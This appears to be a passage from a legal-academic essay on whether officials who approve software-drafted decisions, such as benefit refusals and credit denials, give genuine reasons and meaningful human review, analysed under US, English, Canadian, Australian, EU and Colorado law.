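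Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the comparison in a different way. A person who gives a reason for a decision often commits herself to acting on it in future. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires an equally inexperienced person, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Because she expects this, she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Her explanation may have been wrong when she gave it, but it becomes a better guide to what she will do next. An explanation from a method such as LIME has no such effect on the model. If it wrongly attributes a prediction to someone's age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer intervenes.

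There is some evidence for this view. In one choice blindness study, researchers reversed people's political attitudes and the change lasted for a week, particularly among people who had given reasons for their new attitudes. But in Taya's study, the effect on preferences for faces had largely disappeared after two weeks. Peters also relies on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. That is weak evidence in a benefits office, where each claimant sees only his own letter and may never learn that the officer paid someone else with an identical bank statement.

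Peters limits his argument to a person deciding alone and an AI system deciding alone. When an officer instead signs off on software's recommendations, her written reason can influence future decisions only if she makes those decisions herself. If she cites undeclared income today but approves whatever the software recommends tomorrow, tomorrow's decisions will follow the software's criteria regardless of what she wrote. Her commitment to that reason has an effect only if she is prepared to reject a recommendation that conflicts with it, for instance by refusing to sign when the next claimant's £600 turns out to be a loan repayment.

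Hutcheson's hunches also came later in the process, after he had spent years learning the law and had studied the case. They could reflect facts and rules that he could not easily put into words. An officer who clicks "approve" before opening the file has no such hunch, because she knows nothing about the claimant. The software may still decide much better than an unaided officer, whose hunch may come from the claimant's surname. That accuracy would be the argument for using the software, but it would give the officer who approves the decision no basis for claiming a judgment of her own.

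### Reasons as public justifications

A defender of the officer might say that it is a mistake to focus on what went on in her mind. Philosophers of science often separate how someone discovers an idea from how people justify it, a distinction that Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves, and the dream is no reason to accept or reject it. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom used the distinction to answer the legal realists. He argued that even if a judge reaches a result by a hunch, we can still ask whether the law supports it.

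On this view, a letter of refusal gives the office's justification rather than an account of the officer's thinking, so it does not matter whether she thought of the £600 before or after she signed, as long as it is a good ground. This is partly right, because the claimant can answer a public ground but not an officer's sincere feeling that something was wrong. A letter written in the name of the office, which does not say "I refused your claim because", may not misdescribe her thinking.

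But Kekulé's idea had to face evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. A justification composed after the event protects the claimant only if the officer would sometimes fail to find one. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the probability of a claim, makes this precise:

odds that a refusal is right, given a convincing letter = odds before the letter × (chance of a convincing letter if the refusal is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong)

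In the office with 2,000 claims, half of the software's recommended refusals are right, so the odds before the letter are even. Suppose the officer can write a convincing letter for 90% of the right refusals and 90% of the wrong ones. The fraction is then 1, so half of the refusals with convincing letters are still wrong. If she can write one for only 30% of the wrong refusals, and signs only the refusals with convincing letters, the fraction is 3 and three-quarters of the refusals she signs are right. She contributes something in the second case even if she always looks for her reasons after seeing the recommendation.

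The experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can argue fluently for either side of a question. This ability is useful in a barrister, who faces an opponent and an independent judge. An officer who can defend either outcome equally well usually has no opponent or independent judge, and her letter may be the only argument anyone writes about the claim unless the claimant appeals.

How easily an officer can defend a wrong refusal depends largely on the grounds her office accepts. A rule might allow refusal only for "income above £500 in the month of the claim that the claimant did not declare and that was not a loan repayment". An officer who looks for such income will often find none, and can then withdraw her approval of the refusal. If the office also accepts "not satisfied that the claimant has given a full account of his circumstances", she can complete the refusal letter for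 almost any file.

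## Legal duties to state the reasons for a decision

An officer can easily write a letter justifying a decision when the ground for it is vague, but whether the letter is lawful depends on what kind of reasons the law requires. Some rules require the reasons the decision-maker actually relied on, while others accept any reasons that support the result, whoever thought of them. For example, an American appeal court will uphold a trial judge's correct ruling even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it, but it will not normally do the same for a government agency. Nearly all of these rules predate software that can write reasons.

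### The Chenery rule

The American rule for agencies comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price, but it approved a plan that made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other shareholders received stock in the new company. The Commission said it was only applying principles courts had already set for trustees.

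The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule against managers who trade during one. This might have been a good reason, and Congress had given the Commission wide powers to protect investors. But the Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Under the Chenery rule, a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted.

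The Supreme Court also explained why it treats lower courts differently from agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, an appeal court can supply the right reason, and sending the case back would waste time, but an appeal court can't supply a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency. Stack (2007) adds in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Court regularly upholds federal legislation on grounds that Congress never stated, so agencies face a stricter rule than judges or legislators.

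The rule does not stop an agency from trying again with a better justification. After losing, the Commission "recast its rationale" and reached the same result, as the Supreme Court recounted when it upheld the new order in 1947. The commissioners may have reconsidered with open minds, or they may have wanted the same outcome all along and asked their lawyers for a stronger argument. Either way, they had now adopted the argument as the ground for their decision, so the Court could review it.

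The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended DACA, a programme that had let some 700,000 people who came to the United States as children stay and work there. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum that left Duke's decision in place and added new policy reasons. The Court disregarded the new reasons as post hoc rationalization because Nielsen had not made a new decision. Without one, she could only explain Duke's original reasons more fully.

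Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the rule against post hoc rationalization excludes only arguments that lawyers invent for litigation, not a formal memorandum by the head of the department. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the problem with such reasons is that they come after the decision, regardless of who offers them.

Duke's own explanation failed too. The Attorney General had objected to the work permits and other benefits that came with DACA, but Duke also ended its protection from deportation without discussing whether to keep that part. The government argued that she could reasonably have treated the two as linked. The Supreme Court answered that there might be a valid reason to link them, but that this did not show the department had considered the question. Similarly, the presence of the £600 in the claimant's file does not show that anyone weighed it. But the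 Court looked for signs of consideration in Duke's memorandum, so a paragraph there about keeping the protection from deportation might have been enough, and a language model can write one in seconds.

### A reason made to order

An agency can give a reason on time without having acted on it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), challengers objected to a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court held that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably and explained his choice adequately. He still lost, because the law requires an agency to give its genuine reason, not just one good enough to support the result.

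Ross lost because his department's internal papers did not match his explanation. He had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director failed to get a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security or from another office in the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross spoke to the Attorney General, and their letter requesting the question drew heavily on material from Ross's own staff. The lawyers then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given seemed contrived, and affirmed the order sending the matter back to his department. It said that agencies must offer "genuine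 justifications", since accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of requiring an explanation.

The Court said that an official may still take office with a policy already in mind and ask lawyers to find legal support for it. It also said that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official had other, unstated reasons. In a partial dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason.

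*Commerce* is therefore the American decision that comes closest to requiring officials to state the reason that actually motivated them, but it deals with pretext. Ross's staff knew that they were looking for a rationale. An officer who sincerely but wrongly believes that she decided because of the £600 has not invented a pretext, and there would be no paper trail to show that she is mistaken.

### The Morgan cases

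The challengers in *Commerce* had more than 12,000 pages of internal material to work from. Courts rarely let challengers search such material for an official's real reasons, partly because of rulings in a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents who sold livestock at stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The statute entitled them to a full hearing, and the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and arguments. Assistants could still collect, sift and summarise the evidence. The Secretary stated in his order that he had followed the proper procedure, but the Court did not treat this as conclusive.

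The Secretary then answered written questions and testified about how he had reached his decision. According to *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court's ruling when the case returned, he had read the agents' written arguments and skimmed parts of the enormous record for the gist, and officials in his department had prepared the findings. The Court held his order void for lack of a full hearing. The main fault was that nobody had told the agents what case they had to answer. The Court did not rule that the Secretary had read too little.

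Before the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. The Court said this should never have happened, and compared him to a judge, who can't be cross-examined by the losing side about how he reached his judgment. The Supreme Court kept this protection in *Commerce*, with a narrow exception for a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", though Ross did not testify even in that case.

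Together the cases create a duty that is hard to enforce. The person who decides must consider the evidence, but someone who suspects that she didn't usually can't ask her. There are good arguments for this protection. Without it, everyone who lost a claim could demand a day of the officer's time. The experiments on self-reports also give reason to doubt how reliable her answers would be. A log of when she opened the bank records would be better evidence, and it would be less intrusive because it records what she did instead of what she thought. But the claimant would still have to persuade a court that the log belongs in the record of the decision.

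### How an AI draft can satisfy Chenery

Suppose the Chenery rule applies to the benefits office. At 10:02 the software recommends refusal and drafts a paragraph about the undeclared £600, and the officer approves it within the same minute without reading the file. If the claimant sues, the office's lawyers can defend the refusal on the ground in the record. The office gave that reason when it made the decision, so if Roberts was right that the problem is when a reason is given, not who gives it, it seems not to matter that software wrote it.

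Chenery does not require officials to write their own reasons. Commissioners sign opinions that staff lawyers have drafted, and the grounds become the agency's when it adopts them. A better objection to signing off on an AI-generated decision rests on the purpose of the rule. In 1943, the Court refused to let judges' views replace a judgment that Congress had entrusted to the Commission and that the Commission had not made. If nobody in the benefits office weighed the claim, the office has arguably not made its judgment either, and a software company's model can no more replace that judgment than a court can.

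The office could reply that it made its judgment in advance, when it chose the software, set the grounds for refusal and told its officers to follow the recommendations. That is plausible for a rule such as "income above £500 in the month of the claim", but much less so for whether this credit was income or a loan, because nobody could have decided that before the claim arrived.

The objection also needs proof, which is hard to get under *Morgan*. In *Commerce*, people in several departments spent months looking for a rationale and wrote to each other about it. Software supplies a rationale before the officer asks for one, so nobody has to send emails about finding it. The plaintiffs in the NEH case succeeded partly because the officials had saved ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet.

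*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have a Google AI service read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes about unemployment benefits, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the recommendation signs the decision. One who disagrees must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so disagreeing means more work for her and attention from her employer. An expert quoted in press reports warned that a court hearing a further appeal can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If so, a false finding of fact that a referee adopts in five minutes could be as hard to overturn as one she reached in three hours.

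### Accurate reasons for refusing credit

American credit law comes closest to demanding a faithful explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on the regulation requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It must also disclose a principal factor even if the applicant can't see why it matters. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

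The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with a person's judgment. If the lender refuses an applicant because of the score, the reasons it gives must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and an employee refuses the application after assessing it, the reasons must come from both stages.

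At the first imaginary bank, the software declined a man for his debts without checking his time in his job. Under this rule, the officer's letter citing "short time in current job" would be wrong if she merely approved the recommendation. That ground is permissible and true of the applicant, but it did not produce the refusal. If she assessed the file herself and the bank treats the recommendation as only one factor, she may cite the job, but she must also cite the debts if they were a principal reason. To comply, the bank must know what the software responded to and whether its officers really make a second assessment. It cannot learn this from an attribution that gives the job half the credit.

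In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use a complicated algorithm, and that ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form is not enough if the real reason is something else. The Bureau has since reduced its use of guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. But the duty to give accurate reasons rests on the statute, the regulation and the commentary, not on such guidance, and applicants can themselves sue lenders. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing Regulation B, chiefly in how applicants can prove discrimination, but it did not propose changing the notice requirement.

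### Late reasons in England

English courts usually assess late reasons under *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, a 1995 Court of Appeal decision. A man who had left Greece with his family asked the council for housing and said that relatives had harassed them there. The council replied that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened, so he had made himself homeless intentionally. After the man went to court, the responsible officer swore that he had been willing to accept that the harassment had happened, but had thought that the family could reasonably have stayed anyway.

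In *Ermakov*, the court refused to uphold the decision on the basis of the new reason. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, or exceptionally to correct a slip in them, but not normally to replace them. The officer may well have been telling the truth about what he had thought, but the council still had to defend the reason in its letter. The statute required it to give reasons along with the decision, and a court can't easily tell an honest correction from a justification composed for the hearing. An authority must therefore normally defend its stated reason, even though the court hasn't established that this was the real one. If software writes the letter, the authority must defend the reason the software gave.

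Other English rules concern the decision-maker's reasoning more directly. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest several rules that a claimant could use against an official who relies too much on software. The official might have ignored relevant considerations, failed to find out enough about the facts, or "fettered her discretion" by following the recommendation without thinking it through. The authority for this last ground is a 1970 planning case in which the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court held that the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make the decision.

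No court had applied these principles to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote. They also caution that using software does not prove over-reliance. They cite three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants in total, in which people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, people followed the algorithm less. The experiments compared two kinds of advice, so participants may still have relied too heavily on both. Even so, a claimant will need evidence about the officer who handled their case.

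A British benefits claimant would seldom need to rely on a duty to state reasons, because he can usually appeal to a tribunal that decides for itself whether he is entitled to the money. The tribunal can correct a wrong refusal without finding out why the officer signed it.

### Reasons that justify the outcome in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its current approach in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate, relying on an exception for the children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. Her letter contained little reasoning, but an analyst in her department had written a longer report explaining why the exception covered spies. The Court treated this report as the explanation for her decision.

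The Court found the explanation unreasonable, mainly because the analyst had not addressed strong legal arguments that the exception applied only to people with diplomatic immunity. More generally, it held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must justify the outcome through the reasons she gives. A court may not uphold a justifiable outcome by replacing a flawed basis with a better one. The reasons must also reflect the stakes, so a decision that could take away someone's home or livelihood needs a fuller explanation than a minor one.

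*Vavilov* resembles *Chenery* in holding officials to their stated reasons. But the judges considered whether the reasons addressed the case before the registrar, not whether she had thought of them herself. Canadian law lets an official adopt a subordinate's analysis, and a claimant would have more success challenging what an AI draft left out than the fact that an AI wrote it. The rule is therefore of little use against a thorough draft that nobody read, though it helps when a template ignores the evidence.

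### Whether a decision needs a mental process

In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a letter from a government office is a decision if nobody reached the conclusion in it. The tax office had written to a taxpayer who owed both tax and interest, agreeing to accept about A$839,000 by a certain date and saying that this figure included the interest. He paid on time, and the office then told him that he still owed the interest. An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the result before it went out.

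The Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so nobody had decided to waive the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with automation, and that a government should not be able to disown messages its systems send on the grounds that no human had thought about them.

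In this case the majority's rule protected the office that had not read its own letter, although the rule appears to guard against unthinking sign-off. It could help a claimant who was refused, because if the refusal did not count as a decision, his claim would still be open. It could equally let the office take back a payment by showing that it had approved the payment carelessly.

An officer who clicks "approve" has also done more than the tax official in *Pintarich*, who never considered waiving the interest. The officer saw the word "refuse" and meant to refuse, so she reached a conclusion, even if she knows almost nothing about the case. *Pintarich* would fit better if she approved a batch of fifty recommendations without looking at whose claims were in it.

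### The European duties

EU treaty law requires the Union's institutions to state the reasons for their acts. According to the EU's Court of Justice, the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to defend their rights and for judges to review the act. The court also says the person should normally receive the statement with the decision. It treats failing to give reasons and giving wrong ones as separate faults, so an institution can state its reasons properly and still lose because they are wrong.

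These rules bind EU bodies directly, while a national benefits office is subject mainly to its own country's law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

For national judges, the duty comes largely from the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge must answer the arguments that could determine the outcome, but not every argument the parties raise. The detail required depends on the case, and an appeal court may sometimes simply endorse the lower court's reasons. But in *Helle v. Finland* (1997) the European Court of Human Rights added that a court which does this must in fact have addressed the essential issues, rather than merely approving the lower court's findings. An appeal court that adopted an AI draft would have to meet the same standard. It would again be difficult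 to prove whether the court had done so, because a draft can address every essential issue even if the judge has not addressed any of them.

Sometimes an official cannot state the real reasons for a decision because she does not know them. Dutch tax officials were in this position during much of the 2010s, when a self-learning algorithm picked out childcare benefit claims that looked fraudulent. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, such as dual nationality. Cofone reports in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the civil servants who reviewed flagged claims received no information about why the system had given a family its score. A reviewer in this position could explain what she found in the file, but not why the system had flagged it. More than 26,000 families faced false accusations. Cofone argues that AI does not relieve agencies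 of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though it can make that duty harder to satisfy.

### Whether officials may delegate the thinking

Pasquale, an American law professor writing for an Australian audience, argues that checking an AI draft for mistakes is not enough. He thinks officials in many cases have a duty to consider a claim themselves and cannot delegate it to a machine. His main authority is *Tickner v. Chapman*, a 1995 case about a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women objected to the bridge on grounds that their tradition did not let them disclose publicly. The statute required the minister to consider the representations, but he relied on a summary.

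The judges held that this was not enough. Justice James Burchett wrote that a minister may have help finding out what the documents contain but must judge their worth himself. Justice Susan Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary considers another person's view of the representations. The minister had banned the bridge, as the women wanted, and the court struck down his ban, so such a duty can hurt the people whose words went unread.

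Pasquale anticipates the reply that AI is just another clerk writing memos for a busy official. He answers that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, while a language model predicts words. He also thinks the comparison is irrelevant where the law requires the official to engage with the applicant's own arguments, since a clerk's summary would not satisfy that duty either. This second answer is stronger because it doesn't rely on a disputed account of what language models do. But it applies only where a statute or a court has imposed such a duty, and *Tickner* depended on the wording of one statute.

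Pasquale accepts some automated decisions, such as tickets when a camera films a driver running a red light, and fishing licences as long as people can appeal to a person. He also doubts that a minister must read every page of a long file, such as the 700 pages of submissions in *Carrascalao v. Minister for Immigration* (2017). In that case, the minister had 43 minutes available for two people's files, and the Full Federal Court inferred from the time and the size of the files that he had not properly considered them. The court did not have to rely on anyone's account of what the minister had been thinking.

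Adam Samaha, another American law professor, is much more tolerant of officials who sign without thinking. According to the abstract of his *Rubber Stamps* (2025), reproduced in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he finds the case against the practice "surprisingly limited". He argues that rubber-stamping can produce decisions of acceptable quality at a tolerable cost, or be the best that officials can do when a statute gives them more decisions than they have time to make. He finds that American law largely permits it, and that where the law does require officials to think, the requirement is modest and probably unenforceable.

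In a 2026 review for Jotwell, Daniel Walters explains that Samaha separates formal authority, which belongs to the person who signs, from actual power, which belongs to whoever does the work. An agency head who openly delegates a decision gives the subordinate both, while one who rubber-stamps the subordinate's decision hands over only the power. Walters points out that rubber-stamping is often inefficient, since signing without thought adds a step without improving the decision, and outsiders can't tell what the signatory was thinking. It makes sense mainly when the law requires a particular signatory who can't do all the work.

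The benefits office fits that description if a statute requires an officer to decide each claim and Parliament won't pay for enough officers. Samaha's argument would then excuse the officer for signing without a full review. It would not make the letter true, and the office could tell claimants how it divides the work. His defence is also stronger when the subordinate is human. If an officer adopts a software draft unread, nobody in the office has thought about the claim, whereas the analyst whose report the Canadian registrar adopted had at least thought about Vavilov's citizenship and could answer questions about it.

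The two scholars agree that enforcement is difficult. Pasquale concedes that it may be very hard to find out afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left them to a machine. Notice & Comment reports that Samaha thinks simple remedies such as personal sign-offs have limited effects, and that software which writes reasons makes rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop. His tolerance of rubber-stamping depends partly on whether people can see which decisions an office has chosen not to examine, and the software makes that less likely.

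### The benefits officer's letter under each rule

Suppose the officer approves the refusal at 10:02 without opening the file, finds the £600 at 10:05, and sends a letter that afternoon citing undeclared income. No single office is subject to all of these rules, but each rule can be applied to her letter as if it governed the claim.

| Rule | What a court would examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
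| Chenery and *Regents* | Whether the ground given at the time supports the refusal | The letter passes, because the office needs no later reason |
| *Commerce* | Whether the only stated reason was contrived | It probably passes, unless internal papers show that the office knew the income had played no part |
| *Morgan*, if the statute requires a hearing | Whether the person who decided considered the evidence | She broke the rule if she decided at 10:02, but the claimant can seldom question her |
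| The US credit rule | Whether the letter names the factors that produced the refusal | It passes if the £600 drove the software's recommendation, and fails if a false employment record did |
| *Ermakov* | Whether the office is replacing its stated reason | It passes as long as the office keeps to the income |
| *Vavilov* | Whether the letter justifies the refusal in light of what the claimant submitted | It passes if the letter answers his case |
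| *Pintarich* | Whether she reached a conclusion | She did, since she meant to refuse |
| The EU duty | Whether the reasoning is clear enough to challenge | It probably passes if it identifies the payment and the rule |
| *Tickner* | Whether she considered his representations herself | It fails if the click was the decision, but may pass if she reconsidered the refusal before posting the letter |

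Surprisingly, her letter can comply with the credit rule even though she never weighed the income. When the software determines the refusal, the letter has to describe the factors the software used, and she may have described them correctly by luck.

The result under *Vavilov* would change if the claimant had enclosed a note explaining that a friend was repaying a loan, because he could then challenge a letter that ignored the note. But the software could draft another sentence, such as "You have provided no evidence of a loan", and the officer could approve that without reading it too. The claimant would then have to show that the sentence was wrong or unreasonable, which he could do if he had also enclosed a loan agreement.

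A candid letter might be harder to defend in court than the one she sent. If she wrote that she had approved the software's recommendation before opening the file, she would give the claimant evidence that she had fettered her discretion or failed to consider his representations. Under Chenery, the office would have to defend the refusal on the ground that it trusted the software, which is harder than citing a bank statement. A lawyer for the office would probably tell her to mention only the £600.

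## Laws that require real human review

A lawyer may tell the officer to mention only the £600 in the letter, but under some laws the claimant's rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. If nobody did, the office may have to explain the software to him or reconsider his claim, or it may have had no right to decide that way at all. To apply these laws, a court or regulator must be able to tell whether someone reviewed the decision or only clicked "approve".

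### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

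Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to avoid it simply by putting a person at the end of the process. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, Article 22 still applies if an employee routinely applies the software's output with no actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

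In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article. The draft would let a company rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it. It keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle how much the human has to do.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of the problem in *SCHUFA* (2023), where the software and the human belonged to different companies. A German bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have found out how her score was calculated, since SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the bank did not know.

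The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. An agreement rate doesn't show that the bank's staff were careless, but the ruling applies whether or not they were. An employee who reads the whole file and still gives the score great weight also draws strongly on it.

### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human role more directly in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached those decisions. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that at least two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

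The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had described a procedure but had not established its employees' qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had no chance to give their side to the people deciding. Uber therefore had to tell the drivers about the logic behind the decisions.

Having two reviewers did not help Uber. If both employees look at the same flag and the same trip data, the second is likely to agree with the first whether or not the driver committed fraud. Hearing from the driver might have given them information that the software lacked and that could change their minds, such as that his phone had lost its signal, although it would not prove that they had thought about his case.

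However, the court ruled as it did because Uber offered too little proof, and a better-prepared company could offer more. Uber could have produced the two employees' training records and a page of notes on each driver. But the employees could have written those notes after deciding to follow the flag, and a court would have had trouble detecting this.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions of review in advance for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls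 automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires little of developers. They must enable the officer to stay aware of her tendency to over-rely on the system, but no provision requires anyone to measure whether this reduces her over-reliance. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect on their opinions. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, the Act goes further and generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber's rule, by contrast, required two employees to agree but did not guarantee that they judged separately.

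Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it also covers those a human reviewed. A claimant could use it to learn that the software recommended refusal before an officer opened the file, if the office knows this and discloses it.

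An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for benefits and credit software now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 14, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a claimant would struggle to use Article 86 before that chapter applies.

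A system on the Act's high-risk list may also be exempt from the requirements if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only tidies up work that a person has already finished. Systems that profile people never qualify, which rules out most software that scores claimants or borrowers.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The benefits officer in the running example works in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the old Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

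The consequences are milder than before because most solely automated decisions are now lawful, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, which many benefits claims contain.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, described what it expects in guidance on AI written under the earlier law. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data and other factors. They must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely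 automated.

The regulator uses the agreement rate sensibly, as a reason to ask for more evidence, and lets the organisation explain it. But the explanation will consist largely of the reasons reviewers wrote in the file, and an officer who is good at writing up reasons will have provided plenty.

The phrase "in the taking of the decision" could matter more than "meaningful". If the officer approves the refusal at 10:02 and first opens the file at 10:05, her careful reading came after the decision. The office would reply that it made the decision only when it sent the letter that afternoon, which is fair if she was still ready to cancel the refusal.

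### Colorado's presumption

Under the GDPR and the British test, a decision falls outside the rules if a human is involved enough. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026). The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs and loans. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

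This is close to the counterfactual test, because it concerns what influenced the decision. That is also hard to prove, so the state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that shift the burden of proof. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while making the decision. A recruiter who saw the score must therefore be able to show that it did not influence the decision.

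One of the examples in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't. Staney lists what the employer may rely on:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the output
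- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- authority to carry it out, and expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the output

No other law discussed here is so specific about time. The Cigna doctors would have failed on both time and information, since they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and worked without patients' records. The list is less effective when a reviewer has enough of both. Wrong suggestions swayed many of Dratsch's radiologists even when they had the mammogram in front of them. An employer could prove that the radiologists had reviewed the images, but that would not show that the suggestions had no influence on them.

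Drafts of the rules included other ways to tell whether a review was real. In August the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested considering whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, and whether the decision matched the output. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the same proposal would also have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Such a record is much better evidence than a later account of the review, because the output can't have influenced a judgment made before the decision-maker saw it.

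A decision against the output is also good evidence, if it is the decision under dispute. A manager who hired the candidate with the lowest score was evidently not following the software. Her departures from the score in other cases would be weaker evidence, because the imaginary officer who rejected recommendations at random would have many such departures too.

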